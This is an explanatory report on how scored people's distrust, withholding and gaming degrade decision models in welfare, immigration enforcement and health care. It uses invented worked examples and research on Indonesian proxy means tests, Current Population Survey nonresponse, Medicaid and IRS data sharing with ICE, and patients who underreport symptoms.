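# How distrust and gaming by scored people degrade decision models in welfare, immigration and health

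## What scoring models learn from and how scored people can change it

A decision model turns recorded facts about a person into a score, which an institution uses to decide how to treat that person. Welfare agencies use scores to choose who receives a benefit, border authorities to choose which applicants need a closer look, and health services and insurers to direct care and money. The people a model scores, its scored population, have a stake in the result. They can stay out of the records, withhold facts, answer falsely or rearrange their lives, and the officials and clinicians who fill in the records can do some of this for them. Researchers have often shown that these responses distort the data, but that alone does not prove that decisions got worse. They have much more rarely measured how much worse a working model's decisions became as a result.

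### From records to decisions

To build a model, an agency needs a group of people whose features and labels it already knows. Features are the recorded facts the model takes as input, such as whether a household owns a refrigerator or whether a patient has a diabetes diagnosis. The label is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as the household's monthly spending or whether the patient went into hospital the following year. Fitting the model means choosing a weight for each feature so that the predictions come as close as possible to the labels across the whole group. The agency then applies the weights to new people, for whom it has features but no label, to give each person a score. It grants or refuses a benefit depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. Some years later, the agency may estimate the weights again on newer data, which is called refitting.

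In Indonesia's welfare system, enumerators go door to door every three or four years to interview 25 million households, and officials use the answers to predict incomes (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020, *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*). The same score helps to decide who gets state health insurance for the poor. In immigration, the British Home Office long used a "streaming tool" to sort visit-visa applicants into green, yellow and red, and the colour affected how staff handled the application, according to the privacy group EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm*.

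Some scores come from rules that officials write, not from a model fitted to data. A minister told Parliament that the Home Office's visa tool, which the department switched off on 3 August 2020, had never used artificial intelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). The past results of such a tool can still affect its later scores. DIGIT reported that the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, which brought the legal challenge against the visa tool, alleged that biased enforcement and visa statistics kept certain countries on a list of suspect nationalities, so their applicants were refused more often. The Home Office denied that the tool discriminated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), and withdrew it before a court could rule.

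### A proxy means test, worked through

The Indonesian score is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible assets and traits when nobody can check its income. Rich countries can look at tax records, but those records don't exist where most people work on farms or for cash, so governments there ask about roofs, floors, livestock and motorbikes. They derive the formula's weights from a separate household survey that does measure income or spending. Indonesia's test uses 34 housing characteristics and assets. Households can see the questions, but governments almost always keep the formula secret to make the score harder to manipulate.

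The following example is invented. Suppose a survey yields this formula, in some local currency:

predicted monthly spending per person = 60 + 20 for a television + 30 for a motorbike + 25 for a concrete floor

The 20 means that survey households with a television spent, on average, 20 more per person than otherwise similar households without one, not that a television makes anybody richer. The government pays a benefit to every household that scores below 100. A household with a television and a motorbike scores 60 + 20 + 30 = 110, so it gets nothing. If it hides the television, it scores 60 + 30 = 90 and gets the benefit.

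With these weights, any one of the three possessions keeps a household under the line and any two push it over. A household with two therefore needs to hide only one, and it will pick whichever is easier to hide. Hiding the motorbike lowers the score more, but the extra reduction makes no difference once the score is below 100. A concrete floor is hard to hide from anyone who visits the home.

The formula also makes mistakes when everybody is honest. Among the households that score 110, some spend 125 a head and others spend 95. Those that spend 95 are poor by the government's own standard, but the government turns them away because their possessions make them look better off. If one of them hides its television, the government makes the right decision from a false record. If a household that spends 125 does the same, it receives a payment it should have been refused. Whether hidden televisions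 damage the test therefore depends on who is hiding them, and the census answers don't include that information.

### Four ways to change the data

Withholding means keeping facts out of the record by avoiding a service, refusing a question or not mentioning something. If the family in the example does not open the door, it has no row in the file, which changes the set of people in the data. If it opens the door but declines to say whether it owns a television, a feature is missing. Withholding can also distort labels. A patient who stays away from hospital has no admission on file, so a model that treats "no admission" as "not ill" will learn that the patient's symptoms were harmless. Withholding does the most harm when some kinds of people do it more than others, because nobody can tell from the remaining rows who is absent or how they differed.

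Misreporting is giving a false answer. Banerjee and colleagues mention stories of households throwing a tarpaulin over the television and the motorbike when they see surveyors coming. Such a lie corrupts a feature. Whether it also corrupts labels depends on where the labels come from. In a proxy means test they come from a separate survey, so a lie to the census enumerator gives the formula a bad input but doesn't change its weights. The weights are affected only if people repeat the lie in the data used for the next fitting, which can happen. Banerjee and colleagues found that a television question in the Indonesian targeting census lowered the number of televisions people reported in a later national survey that had no role in choosing beneficiaries.

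People can also change their real circumstances. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, England and Scotland taxed windows as a visible sign of wealth, and owners boarded them up. The household in the example could sell its television to a cousin. Its features and label would then be accurate and nobody would be missing from the data, but the government would pay a family that is as well off as before. Such sales break the relation between feature and label on which the formula relies.

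Theorists of strategic classification study prediction when people change their features in response to the decision rule, and they often divide these changes into faking and improvement. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) give each loan applicant a true feature and an observed one. Faking raises only the observed value, while improvement raises both, but faking is easier. This distinction suits a bank, since an applicant who earns more is a better credit risk. It fits a proxy means test less well, because a family that sells its television changes both the true feature and the observed one while its spending stays the same. A welfare agency therefore has to keep track of the possession, the record of it and the poverty it is supposed to indicate.

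The fourth response comes from the intermediary, meaning the official, caseworker, clinician or insurer who records data about the scored person. An enumerator who feels sorry for a family can falsely record "no television" without being asked. Intermediaries can also change more of the data than the family can. An enumerator can falsify a feature, but can also skip a house, which changes who is in the file. A clinician who enters a diagnosis the patient does not have alters a feature in a model that predicts costs from diagnoses, and a label in a model that predicts the diagnosis itself.

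The family that lied about its television, the family that sold it and the family whose enumerator left it out as a favour all have the same record in the government's file: no television, one motorbike, 90 points. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the file. Banerjee and colleagues used shops' sales figures, which showed no fall in television sales to match the fall in reported ownership, and concluded that the fall was almost entirely a change in reporting rather than in ownership.

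### Distrust, gaming and honest error

The four responses describe what happens to the data, but the motive behind them determines which way the data are skewed. Gaming is changing a feature, in reality or only on paper, to get a better score without changing what the score is meant to measure. People who game a model want to be scored and to score well. Distrust is fear of how an institution will use the data, and people who distrust an institution may not want to be scored at all. A chilling effect occurs when distrust leads eligible people to give up a service.

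Distrust and gaming can push answers in opposite directions. A patient who fears that an employer will learn of their depression doesn't mention it, and so looks healthier than they are. An insurer that earns more for sicker members has a reason to make the same patient look sicker. In the invented village, gaming adds ineligible households to the benefit list and distrust removes eligible ones. Suppose ten families who spend 110 a head hide their televisions, and ten families who spend 70 don't open the door because they think the police will see the list. The government pays the same number of families as it would have if everyone had answered fully and honestly, so the budget and caseload look right even though twenty families got the wrong decision.

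Fear can also make people look poorer than they are. A trader who believes that the enumerator reports to the tax office will hide a motorbike, just as someone gaming the score would. Their records will look the same, so an analyst cannot infer the motive from the direction of the error.

Honest error is unintended, as when a claimant misunderstands a question or a clerk types the wrong figure. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tries to separate it from fraud every year. A specialist team checks a sample of benefit claims, and the department sorts the wrong payments into fraud, claimant error and official error, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*. For 2025-26 the department estimated that it had overpaid 3.2 per cent of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimant error for 0.6 and official error for 0.4, according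 to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2026).

So by the department's estimate, a little under a third of the overpaid money involved no dishonesty. The figures rest on reviewers' classifications and do not measure proven fraud, as DWP's *Background information and methodology note* warns. They also count money rather than false features, so they miss lies that leave the payment unchanged. Because the sample consists of claims, it leaves out people who were too frightened to claim, so the figures provide a good deal of information about gaming and error but almost none about distrust.

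### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Writers on this subject usually cite one of two "laws" from the 1970s. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who worked on evaluating public programmes, proposed that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". By his own account, his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It included police departments that, under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, left some complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. In this report's terms, the police were intermediaries who changed the set of cases in the data.

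Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist, stated what became Goodhart's law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies as the first reference to the law. He was writing about the money supply. Central banks had chosen the measure of money that tracked national income most steadily and begun using it to guide policy, and the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that survives as Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he later called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He granted that the oil shock and other disturbances would have weakened such relationships anyway, but found it remarkable that those for the chosen targets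 weakened most. He also noticed that authorities who have set a target may adjust their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation, to claim success.

The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, and it claims more than Goodhart did. The Back of Mind newsletter post *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the counterexample of a thermostat, which targets the temperature it measures without making the thermometer less accurate. Goodhart was writing about proxies, quantities that people use to guide decisions because they have correlated with the thing they care about. Television ownership in a proxy means test is one such proxy.

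Campbell and Goodhart left a great deal open. They did not say who does the distorting or by what route, how much pressure it takes, how fast the relation decays or how much of it survives. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, observe that neither man set his law out formally, and they separate four mechanisms that go by the one name:

- If a score equals true need plus random noise, the people with the most extreme scores owe part of their place to the noise. They call this regressional, and it needs no dishonesty.
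- The relation between score and need may fail at extreme values that the original data hardly covered (extremal).
- The authority's own action can break the link (causal), as when a government hands out free televisions and then goes on counting them as a sign of wealth.
- Other people with aims of their own can break it (adversarial), and here the hidden television belongs.

An overseer who finds that a score has stopped predicting well therefore cannot conclude from either law that anybody cheated. The remedies also differ, since audits may catch a hidden television but do not reduce noise.

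Neither law mentioned how difficult or expensive it is for people to respond. Goodhart returned to this almost fifty years later. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who weigh a more favorable prediction against the difficulty and expense of manipulating each feature, and finds that the incentive to manipulate a feature grows with the weight the formula gives it. If the statistician knows how difficult and expensive each feature is to manipulate, the formula can allow for the manipulation in advance. This result assumes that the formula was fitted on data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate it, and a welfare agency can rarely be sure it has such data after its first round of benefits.

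## People who avoid or refuse official records

Every survey and benefit office loses some people because letters go astray, claimants move house, or parents leave forms unfinished. A model can still work well if the missing people resemble the ones who remain. But fear drives away particular people, often the ones an agency most needs to find. This is called selective missingness, and an agency cannot detect it from the remaining data.

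### A survey of 1,000 people

In this invented example, a health agency writes to 1,000 people to learn how many are at high risk of a hospital admission in the coming year. The true number is 100, or 10 per cent. Of the other 900 people, 90 per cent reply (810 people). Only 60 per cent of the high-risk people reply (60 people), because many of them are afraid of what the agency will do with their answers. The agency therefore calculates that 60 of 870 people, or 6.9 per cent, are at high risk, even though every reply is truthful. It knows that 130 people did not reply, but it does not know that 40 of them are at high risk.

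Statisticians usually deal with non-response by reweighting. They take a trait known for everybody, including the people who did not reply, and give replies more weight where they are scarce. Suppose the agency's address list puts 500 of the people south of a river and 500 north of it, and that 60 of the high-risk people live in the south and 40 in the north. If fear is the same on both sides, the agency gets 432 replies from the south and 438 from the north. It counts each southern reply as 500/432 = 1.16 people and each northern one as 500/438 = 1.14. The estimate stays at 6.9 per cent, because the weights correct only for the difference in reply rates between south and north, and those rates are almost equal.

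Reweighting would have worked if replying had depended only on district. Suppose that 60 per cent of southerners and 90 per cent of northerners answer, whatever their risk. The agency then has 36 high-risk people among 300 southern replies and 36 among 450 northern ones, a raw rate of 9.6 per cent. If it counts each southern reply as 500/300 people and each northern one as 500/450, it recovers the true 60 and 40, and the estimate is exactly 10 per cent. This works only if, within each district, the people who reply resemble the people who don't. Fear breaks that condition when the frightened people are also the high-risk ones, and the agency can't reweight for fear because address lists don't record it.

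The effect on a model depends on how evenly the fear is spread. The table compares the first example, where fear is equal, with a case in which only half of the high-risk southerners reply but three-quarters of the high-risk northerners do.

| District | True high-risk rate | Rate among replies, equal fear | Rate among replies, more fear in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| South (500 people) | 12% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
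| North (500 people) | 8% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Both | 10% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

If people in both districts are equally afraid, the south still looks about one and a half times as risky as the north, so a model fitted to the replies ranks people correctly. In logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, if the chance that a reply is missing depends only on the outcome, the missing replies shift the constant but don't change the weights on the features. An agency with enough nurses for one district would send them to the right one, but an agency that sends nurses wherever the predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent would send none, even though the south's true risk is above that threshold.

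If fear is greater in the south, the ranking is lost too. The two districts look almost the same, and the model gives almost no weight to living in the south. The overall rate among the replies is 6.9 per cent in both cases, so the agency can't tell from that figure which problem it has.

### The Current Population Survey in 2025

American economists have argued since 2025 over whether the Current Population Survey had this problem. The survey interviews about 60,000 households a month, and the United States uses it to calculate the unemployment rate. Between January and November 2025, while the government was stepping up arrests and deportations, the survey's estimate of the immigrant population aged 16 and over fell by 1.86 million, to 48.54 million. The Congressional Budget Office had projected a rise of 408,000 for the year. Either many immigrants had left, or many who stayed had stopped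 answering the survey.

In the St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data* (2025), the economists Alexander Bick and Kevin Bloodworth examined the number of people who actually took part in the survey.

| Group | Respondents, January 2025 | Change in respondents by November | Change in estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 68,069 | −6.2% | +3.80 million |
| Naturalised immigrants | 6,142 | −5.6% | +0.36 million |
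| Non-naturalised immigrants | 5,867 | −16.6% | −2.22 million |

The number of non-naturalised respondents fell by about ten percentage points more than the numbers of native-born and naturalised respondents. The native-born population estimate looks odd because it rose by 3.8 million, about 2.6 times the average yearly rise before the pandemic, even though fewer native-born people responded.

The survey's weights produce that rise. The Census Bureau scales up the answers to match population totals it has set in advance by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but it has no such totals for citizenship or place of birth. If the Bureau puts the number of Hispanic women of a certain age at 30,000 and ten of them answer, six native-born and four immigrants, each stands for 3,000 people. If two of the immigrants stop answering, each of the remaining eight women stands for 3,750. The estimate for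 native-born women rises from 18,000 to 22,500, and the estimate for immigrants falls from 12,000 to 7,500. The estimates would change in the same way if the two women had left the country, so no one can tell from the weighted figures which happened.

Bick and Bloodworth therefore checked the survey against payrolls. Employers reported 499,000 more jobs between January and November, or about 512,000 on the household survey's broader definition of work. If the native-born population grew by 1 million, as the Budget Office projected, and 59 per cent of those people worked, they would have filled 590,000 jobs. Immigrant employment must then have fallen by the difference, 78,000. Since 63.5 per cent of immigrants worked, that implies a net departure of about 123,000 people. Federal Reserve staff thought that the true number of new jobs was nearer 187,000, which would raise the net departure to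 627,000. Both estimates are far below the survey's fall of 1.86 million, and Bick and Bloodworth concluded that most of that fall came from immigrants who had stayed in the country but stopped taking part in the survey.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the share of native-born people in work did not change. The native-born population aged 16 and over is about 222 million, so a rise of half a percentage point in that share would mean 1.1 million more of them had jobs. Under the original payroll figure, nearly 1.9 million immigrants would then have left, which would account for the entire fall in the survey. An increase that large is hard to believe because unemployment rose during 2025, but a smaller one would still change the estimate by several hundred thousand.

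The most detailed case that the fall was real comes from the Center for Immigration Studies, a Washington think tank that favours lower immigration. Camarota and Zeigler (2025), in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, pointed out that immigrant numbers were lower in every month after January, which a single bad sample could not explain. Monthly job growth had also dropped, from an average of 171,000 in late 2024 to 27,000 between May and August. They argued that the survey's weights made a decline harder to detect, because the Bureau had built continued high immigration into its 2025 totals. This made the survey's Hispanic and Asian populations grow every month, yet the immigrant count still fell. On jobs, they estimated that about a third of the lost immigrant workers were illegal immigrants paid in cash, who never appear on a payroll, and argued that Americans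 who had been outside the labour force could have taken some of the jobs that immigrants left.

Camarota and Zeigler's argument about payrolls is a fair challenge to the St. Louis calculation, but their evidence on willingness to answer is weaker. They found no sudden fall in the overall response rate, but non-naturalised immigrants made up only about 7 per cent of respondents in January. If a tenth of them dropped out, the overall rate would fall by roughly half a percentage point. Camarota and Zeigler calculated that the July rate was 0.6 per cent below its earlier trend, which is about the gap such a withdrawal would leave, although ordinary fluctuation could also account for it. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026), a research group in Virginia, also found no consistent link between the response rate and the number of immigrants, but granted that the rates for native-born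 and foreign-born people could move in opposite directions.

Camarota and Zeigler also found that the share of people who skipped the questions about birthplace and citizenship had stayed low. That share covers only people who took part, so it misses families who don't open the door. It also misses immigrants who falsely claim to be native-born. The additional loss of non-naturalised respondents comes to about 600 people, who would hardly be noticeable among the 68,000 native-born respondents if they had claimed to be native-born.

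The two sides also disagree about newcomers to the survey. Households are interviewed for four months, left out for eight, then interviewed for four more. Camarota and Zeigler expected frightened people to refuse the first interview, but saw no sudden change there up to August. Bick and Bloodworth, who had data to November and looked only at non-naturalised immigrants, found that the extra losses were much larger among people in their first four months of interviews than among those returning after the break. That pattern fits reluctance to take part better than emigration, which would shrink both groups.

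The Center for Immigration Studies has since lowered its figure. After the Census Bureau introduced new population totals in early 2026, Camarota (2026), in *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought*, used them to report a fall of 1.1 million between January 2025 and February 2026. The new totals also show how much the estimate depends on the weights. The National Foundation for American Policy noted that between December 2025 and January 2026 the native-born population aged 16 and over apparently shrank by 664,000 while the foreign-born population grew by 830,000, and it found neither change believable. The real fall is probably larger than 123,000 and well below 1.86 million. The rest of the gap comes from a mixture of nonresponse and weighting that nobody has yet separated.

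The Current Population Survey case shows that frightened people can drop out of a well-run survey, and that standard weights may then overcount another group. It doesn't show that any model made worse decisions. The survey doesn't score households, and their answers don't affect their benefits. The link to decision models is an inference, but a small one. If the poorest non-citizens stop answering the survey used to build a proxy means test, the agency fits its formula to the spending of everyone else.

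### Benefits that eligible people give up

The best evidence that fear keeps people away comes from earlier periods, when enforcement rose at different times in different places, so researchers could compare places. In *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), the economist Tara Watson studied Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, around the welfare reforms of the 1990s. Fewer children of non-citizens were enrolled where federal immigration enforcement increased, even when the children were citizens and entitled to Medicaid. Watson concluded that enforcement explained much of the drop in immigrant enrolment that others had attributed to welfare reform.

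*Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), by Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang, examines Secure Communities, a programme that between 2008 and 2014 allowed federal officers to check the immigration status of anyone local police arrested. It reached different counties at different dates. As it spread, Hispanic citizens became less likely to sign up for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act and to take food stamps, especially if they lived with non-citizens. There was little change in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. Because these citizens could not be deported themselves, Alsan and Yang concluded that fear had spread through families and neighbourhoods.

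California offers a current and less certain example. Its version of Medicaid, Medi-Cal, covered low-income adults regardless of immigration status in 2025. According to UCLA LPPI's *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*, a 2026 study, enrolment in this expansion group, mostly undocumented adults, rose from about 1.42 million at the start of the year to nearly 1.45 million by the middle. Immigration arrests in the state more than tripled from June, and by December enrolment had fallen to about 1.38 million. The researchers divided the loss of about 70,000 people between July and December into three parts:

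- *General trend: 33,400 people, or 48 per cent.* Enrolment among other Medi-Cal adults fell by 2.3 per cent in the same months, and this is the loss that the expansion group would have had if it had shrunk at that rate. It actually shrank by 4.8 per cent.
- *Arrests: 13,700 people, or 20 per cent.* Immigration officers arrested about 18,400 adults in California in this period. The researchers left out those who came straight from jail or prison or whom officers caught at the border, since they could not have been enrolled.
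- *Unexplained: 22,900 people, or 33 per cent.* The researchers regard this remainder as consistent with a chilling effect.

The third figure is the remainder after subtraction, so it would include the effect of anything else that affected only the expansion group. The researchers suggest, for example, that the governor's proposal in May 2025 to close the programme to new undocumented adults from 2026 may have put people off applying or renewing. However, the figure for arrests is probably too high, because not everyone arrested had been enrolled, and this makes the remainder too small.

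The comparison group is also an imperfect baseline, because the two groups were already on different trends before the arrests increased. In the first half of the year the expansion group grew by 1.9 per cent while other adult enrolment fell by 1.3 per cent. If the expansion group would otherwise have kept growing, the true effect of fear is larger than 22,900. If most of the people who wanted to join had already done so, the estimate may be about right or too large. Latino enrolment fell by 5.5 per cent and non-Latino enrolment by 6.0 per cent, although one would expect a larger fall among Latinos if fear were concentrated among them.

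State officials told KFF Health News' *Medi-Cal Immigrant Enrollment Is Dropping. Researchers Point to Trump's Policies* that the decline came mostly from eligibility checks, which the state had suspended during the pandemic and then restarted. Two researchers replied that California had fully resumed the checks by mid-2024, a year before the decline began. By the news service's count, almost 100,000 immigrants without legal status left Medi-Cal between June and December. They were about a quarter of everyone who left, although this group makes up only 11 per cent of members. Avoidance was also uneven. A health worker in San Bernardino described clients who would not even go outside to water their plants, while an enrolment manager in Oxnard, who mostly helps Indigenous Mexican farmworkers, had seen no drop. Such differences between communities would distort the ranking, as in the example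 of the two districts, instead of producing a uniform shortfall.

People who avoid public programmes out of fear may not return when the threat ends. Under the American "public charge" test, officials can refuse permanent residence to someone they expect to depend on the government. The first Trump administration widened the test to count Medicaid, food and housing assistance. Several courts blocked the change and President Biden rescinded it, but in November 2025 the government proposed a new version of the wider test. KFF Health News reports that some families kept avoiding the programmes after the rescission, and UCLA LPPI cites a 2022 study that found the same among some Latino and Asian immigrants in California. An agency that treats the years after such a policy as normal and refits its model on them may therefore still be using data that leave these people out.

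Other people use a service but decline to answer its questions. A 2023 Florida law requires hospitals that accept Medicaid to ask patients about their immigration status, and patients may refuse to answer. In the state's figures, 92 per cent said they were citizens or lawfully present, 7 per cent declined and under 1 per cent said they were in the country unlawfully. Even if every answer was true, the undocumented share of patients could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to nearly 8 per cent, depending on who declined. Some refusals must come from citizens who resent the question. Some of the 92 per cent may have answered falsely, and the figures leave out people who stayed away from the hospital because of the question. A model that treated refusal as a sign of unlawful status would penalise citizens who value their privacy, while one that dropped the refusals would do what the health agency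 did with its 130 missing replies.

### Addresses from Medicaid and tax records

Immigrants had some reason to be cautious. Federal and state agencies used to assure people who applied for Medicaid that immigration officers would not use their information, according to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026). In July 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicaid signed an agreement giving Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to enrolment records, including names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers that people had supplied under the earlier promise. Guarantees on data use can encourage people to provide their details only as long as people expect the guarantees to last.

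KFF and the *New York Times* surveyed immigrant adults in 2025, before the official notice of data sharing, when most immigrants could not have known of the change. About half were already at least somewhat concerned that health officials or providers would pass their information to immigration authorities. Fourteen per cent said that they or a relative had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries, as did 48 per cent of those who were probably undocumented. Immigrants who do see a doctor may still withhold information.

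Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025) that ICE mainly wanted current addresses from Medicaid. ICE uses addresses in ELITE, a tool the data company Palantir built for it. *Palantir's surveillance tech allegedly fuels 'indiscriminate' and 'violent' ICE operations* (Cox, 2026) describes the tool from its user guide. An officer sees a map of people ICE might deport and can open a file on each, with a photograph, a date of birth and an address. Each address has an "address confidence score" out of 100 (the guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25), based on its source and how recent it is.

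The guide lists the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, as one source of addresses. The Department of Homeland Security describes the tool more narrowly in its *AI Use Case Inventory*, as a system that extracts addresses from messy documents such as warrants and criminal records. It classifies the system as not high-impact.

Officers use the map to decide where to go, so the score given to an address affects people. Avoidance probably makes the score less useful, although no published test supports this inference. A family that stops renewing its Medicaid coverage stops reporting its moves, so the newest address on file gets older. Since the score takes age into account, some of this would correctly appear as lower confidence. But if the tool converts age into confidence based on people in general, a two-year-old address would get the same score for a family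 that has stayed put as for one that dropped its coverage and moved for fear of being found. The second address is more likely to be wrong, and a stranger may be living there.

Medicaid records can be stale or misleading even when nobody avoids them. The files that researchers receive are generally almost two years old, though KFF thinks the government probably has newer ones. The researchers' files also don't show who is in the country unlawfully. The closest category, people eligible only for emergency care, includes many who are in the country lawfully, so an officer who relied on it would pursue the wrong people even if everyone had enrolled and reported every change of address.

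The courts have narrowed this use of Medicaid data without ending it. In August 2025 Chhabria blocked it for the states that had sued, and in December he allowed ICE to receive basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of people unlawfully in the country. In January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including legal residents, which was more than the order allowed. Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE had passed this file to Palantir, that the Medicaid agency later sent it to ICE a second time by mistake, and that half a dozen ICE users still had copies after the agency said it had deleted the file. ICE said it had not used the re-sent file for enforcement, and Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data.

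Chhabria temporarily paused the transfers in May. According to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, he ruled on 3 September that ICE may not have data on immigrants with valid visas, and told the parties to work out protection for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. His orders cover only the 22 states in the case. A judge in New York refused to stop the federal health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

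The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, made a similar reversal. It had long told immigrants without Social Security numbers that it would keep their tax data private, according to Brookings, but in April 2025 the government agreed to let ICE request addresses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE then sent a list of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned addresses for 47,289 of them (3.7 per cent). In nine cases out of ten, the IRS had matched a name and a taxpayer number without checking the address that ICE was legally required to supply. Some of those addresses read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street.

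Immigrants' fear of filing tax returns is unlikely to be the main reason for the low match rate. The government signed the agreement in April 2025 and the IRS handed over the addresses that summer, so the agency was searching records it had mostly built up in earlier years, when its promise of privacy still stood. Many people on ICE's list may never have filed a return, and others may have had a wrong or missing number in ICE's file. The published figures don't separate these causes. If immigrants do stop filing, the effect would appear in later years, when the IRS would have outdated addresses for some people and no records for others.

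Two injunctions now restrict the IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE and ICE from using it. On 8 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stops the IRS from sharing the data except in strict compliance with tax law. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges as writing that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" that law. In February 2026 a Massachusetts court forbade ICE to use the addresses it already had, and the government's appeal was due for argument on 7 October. The agreement between the agencies still stands, because the Washington court found in February that tax law probably permits the sharing it describes. An immigrant deciding whether to file a tax return would need to follow all of this to know how safe their address is.

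### Police contact, child protection and the Allegheny score

Contact with the police or courts may also lead people to avoid official records. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two surveys that follow young Americans into adulthood, with samples of 15,170 and 8,894. People who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than others to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups, which mostly don't keep records. If poverty or unsociability alone explained the difference, they should have avoided these groups too. The comparison is still observational, and people who have had such contact differ from others in ways that the surveys may have missed.

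*Concealment and Constraint* (Kelley Fong, 2019) draws on interviews with 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, who knew that doctors, teachers and social workers could report them to child protection, which can take children away. Most kept using these services because their families needed them, but they hid hardship, trouble at home and details of how they raised their children from anyone who might report them. Their records therefore include the visits but understate the families' difficulties.

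Some child-protection agencies use records like these to score families. Since 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone calls to report concern about a child. The tool uses the county's data on earlier reports, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment and, in its first version, public benefits. It scores from 1 to 20 how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years, and the call screener considers the score when deciding whether to investigate.

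If Allegheny parents act like the people Brayne and Fong studied, the tool will lack data on parents who avoid services out of fear. A mother who gives up addiction treatment because she is afraid of a report has no treatment record, and may well get a lower score than a mother in the same trouble who seeks help. Data are also missing for wealthier parents who pay a private therapist, though not because of fear, a criticism that the political scientist Virginia Eubanks made in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The training labels are affected too, because the county can remove only children it has heard about, so a family that hides successfully is recorded as a family without a problem. These effects are inferred from how the tool works. Brayne's surveys and Fong's interviews did not cover how Allegheny families responded to the score or measure whether it became less accurate.

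## Patients who withhold facts from clinicians

If a woman with diabetes keeps every appointment but doesn't mention that she passed out last month, her file looks the same as that of a patient who had no such episode, because medical records seldom distinguish events that didn't happen from events that nobody mentioned. Anyone who trains a model on such files counts her as a patient who stayed well. This is a label error, meaning that the recorded outcome differs from the true one.

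### How silence becomes a wrong label

For any group of patients who share the same features, the rate a model learns is a product:

recorded rate = true rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the chance that a true case gets recorded, which requires the patient to mention it and the clinician to write it down. If x is the patient's features, then P(recorded | x) = P(ill | x) × P(reported | ill, x). The formula leaves out false diagnoses, which insurers sometimes have a motive to add.

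As with the replies from the two districts, a reporting rate that is the same for everybody lowers every prediction but keeps the ranking, while an uneven one can hide a real difference or create one that doesn't exist. In this invented clinic, a fifth of the patients have a severe episode of some illness each year, whether or not they drive. Drivers report far fewer of their episodes because they are afraid of losing their licences.

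| | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 |
| Patients who had an episode | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Reporting rate | 30% | 90% |
| Patients with an episode on record | 36 (6%) | 72 (18%) |

A model fitted to these records gives non-drivers three times the risk of drivers, although the true risk is equal, because it has learned who reports episodes. The usual check won't reveal the mistake, because the clinic tests the model on other records from the same patients. More records of the same kind would only make the clinic more confident in the wrong estimate. If the clinic offers extra care to the 400 people with the highest scores, all of them will be non-drivers. According to its records, it will reach 72 of the 108 patients who had an episode, or two-thirds, but it will actually reach 80 of 200, or 40 per cent. Choosing 400 patients at random would reach the same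 share on average.

### The Danish licence rule

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin, which can lower their blood sugar too far. This is called hypoglycaemia, and doctors class an episode as severe if the patient needs another person's help. A severe episode while driving can be fatal. In January 2012 Denmark, following European Union law, began withdrawing the licences of drivers who had more than one severe episode in a year.

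Before 2012, a Danish doctor could tell a patient to stop driving for a while, and informed the authorities only if the patient ignored the advice. Under the new rule, patients were expected to report their episodes and doctors had to act on them. The physician Ulrik Pedersen-Bjergaard described the change in a news report that Northerner copied to a British diabetes forum in *New EU Driving Rules for Type 1 Diabetes Could Spell Danger*.

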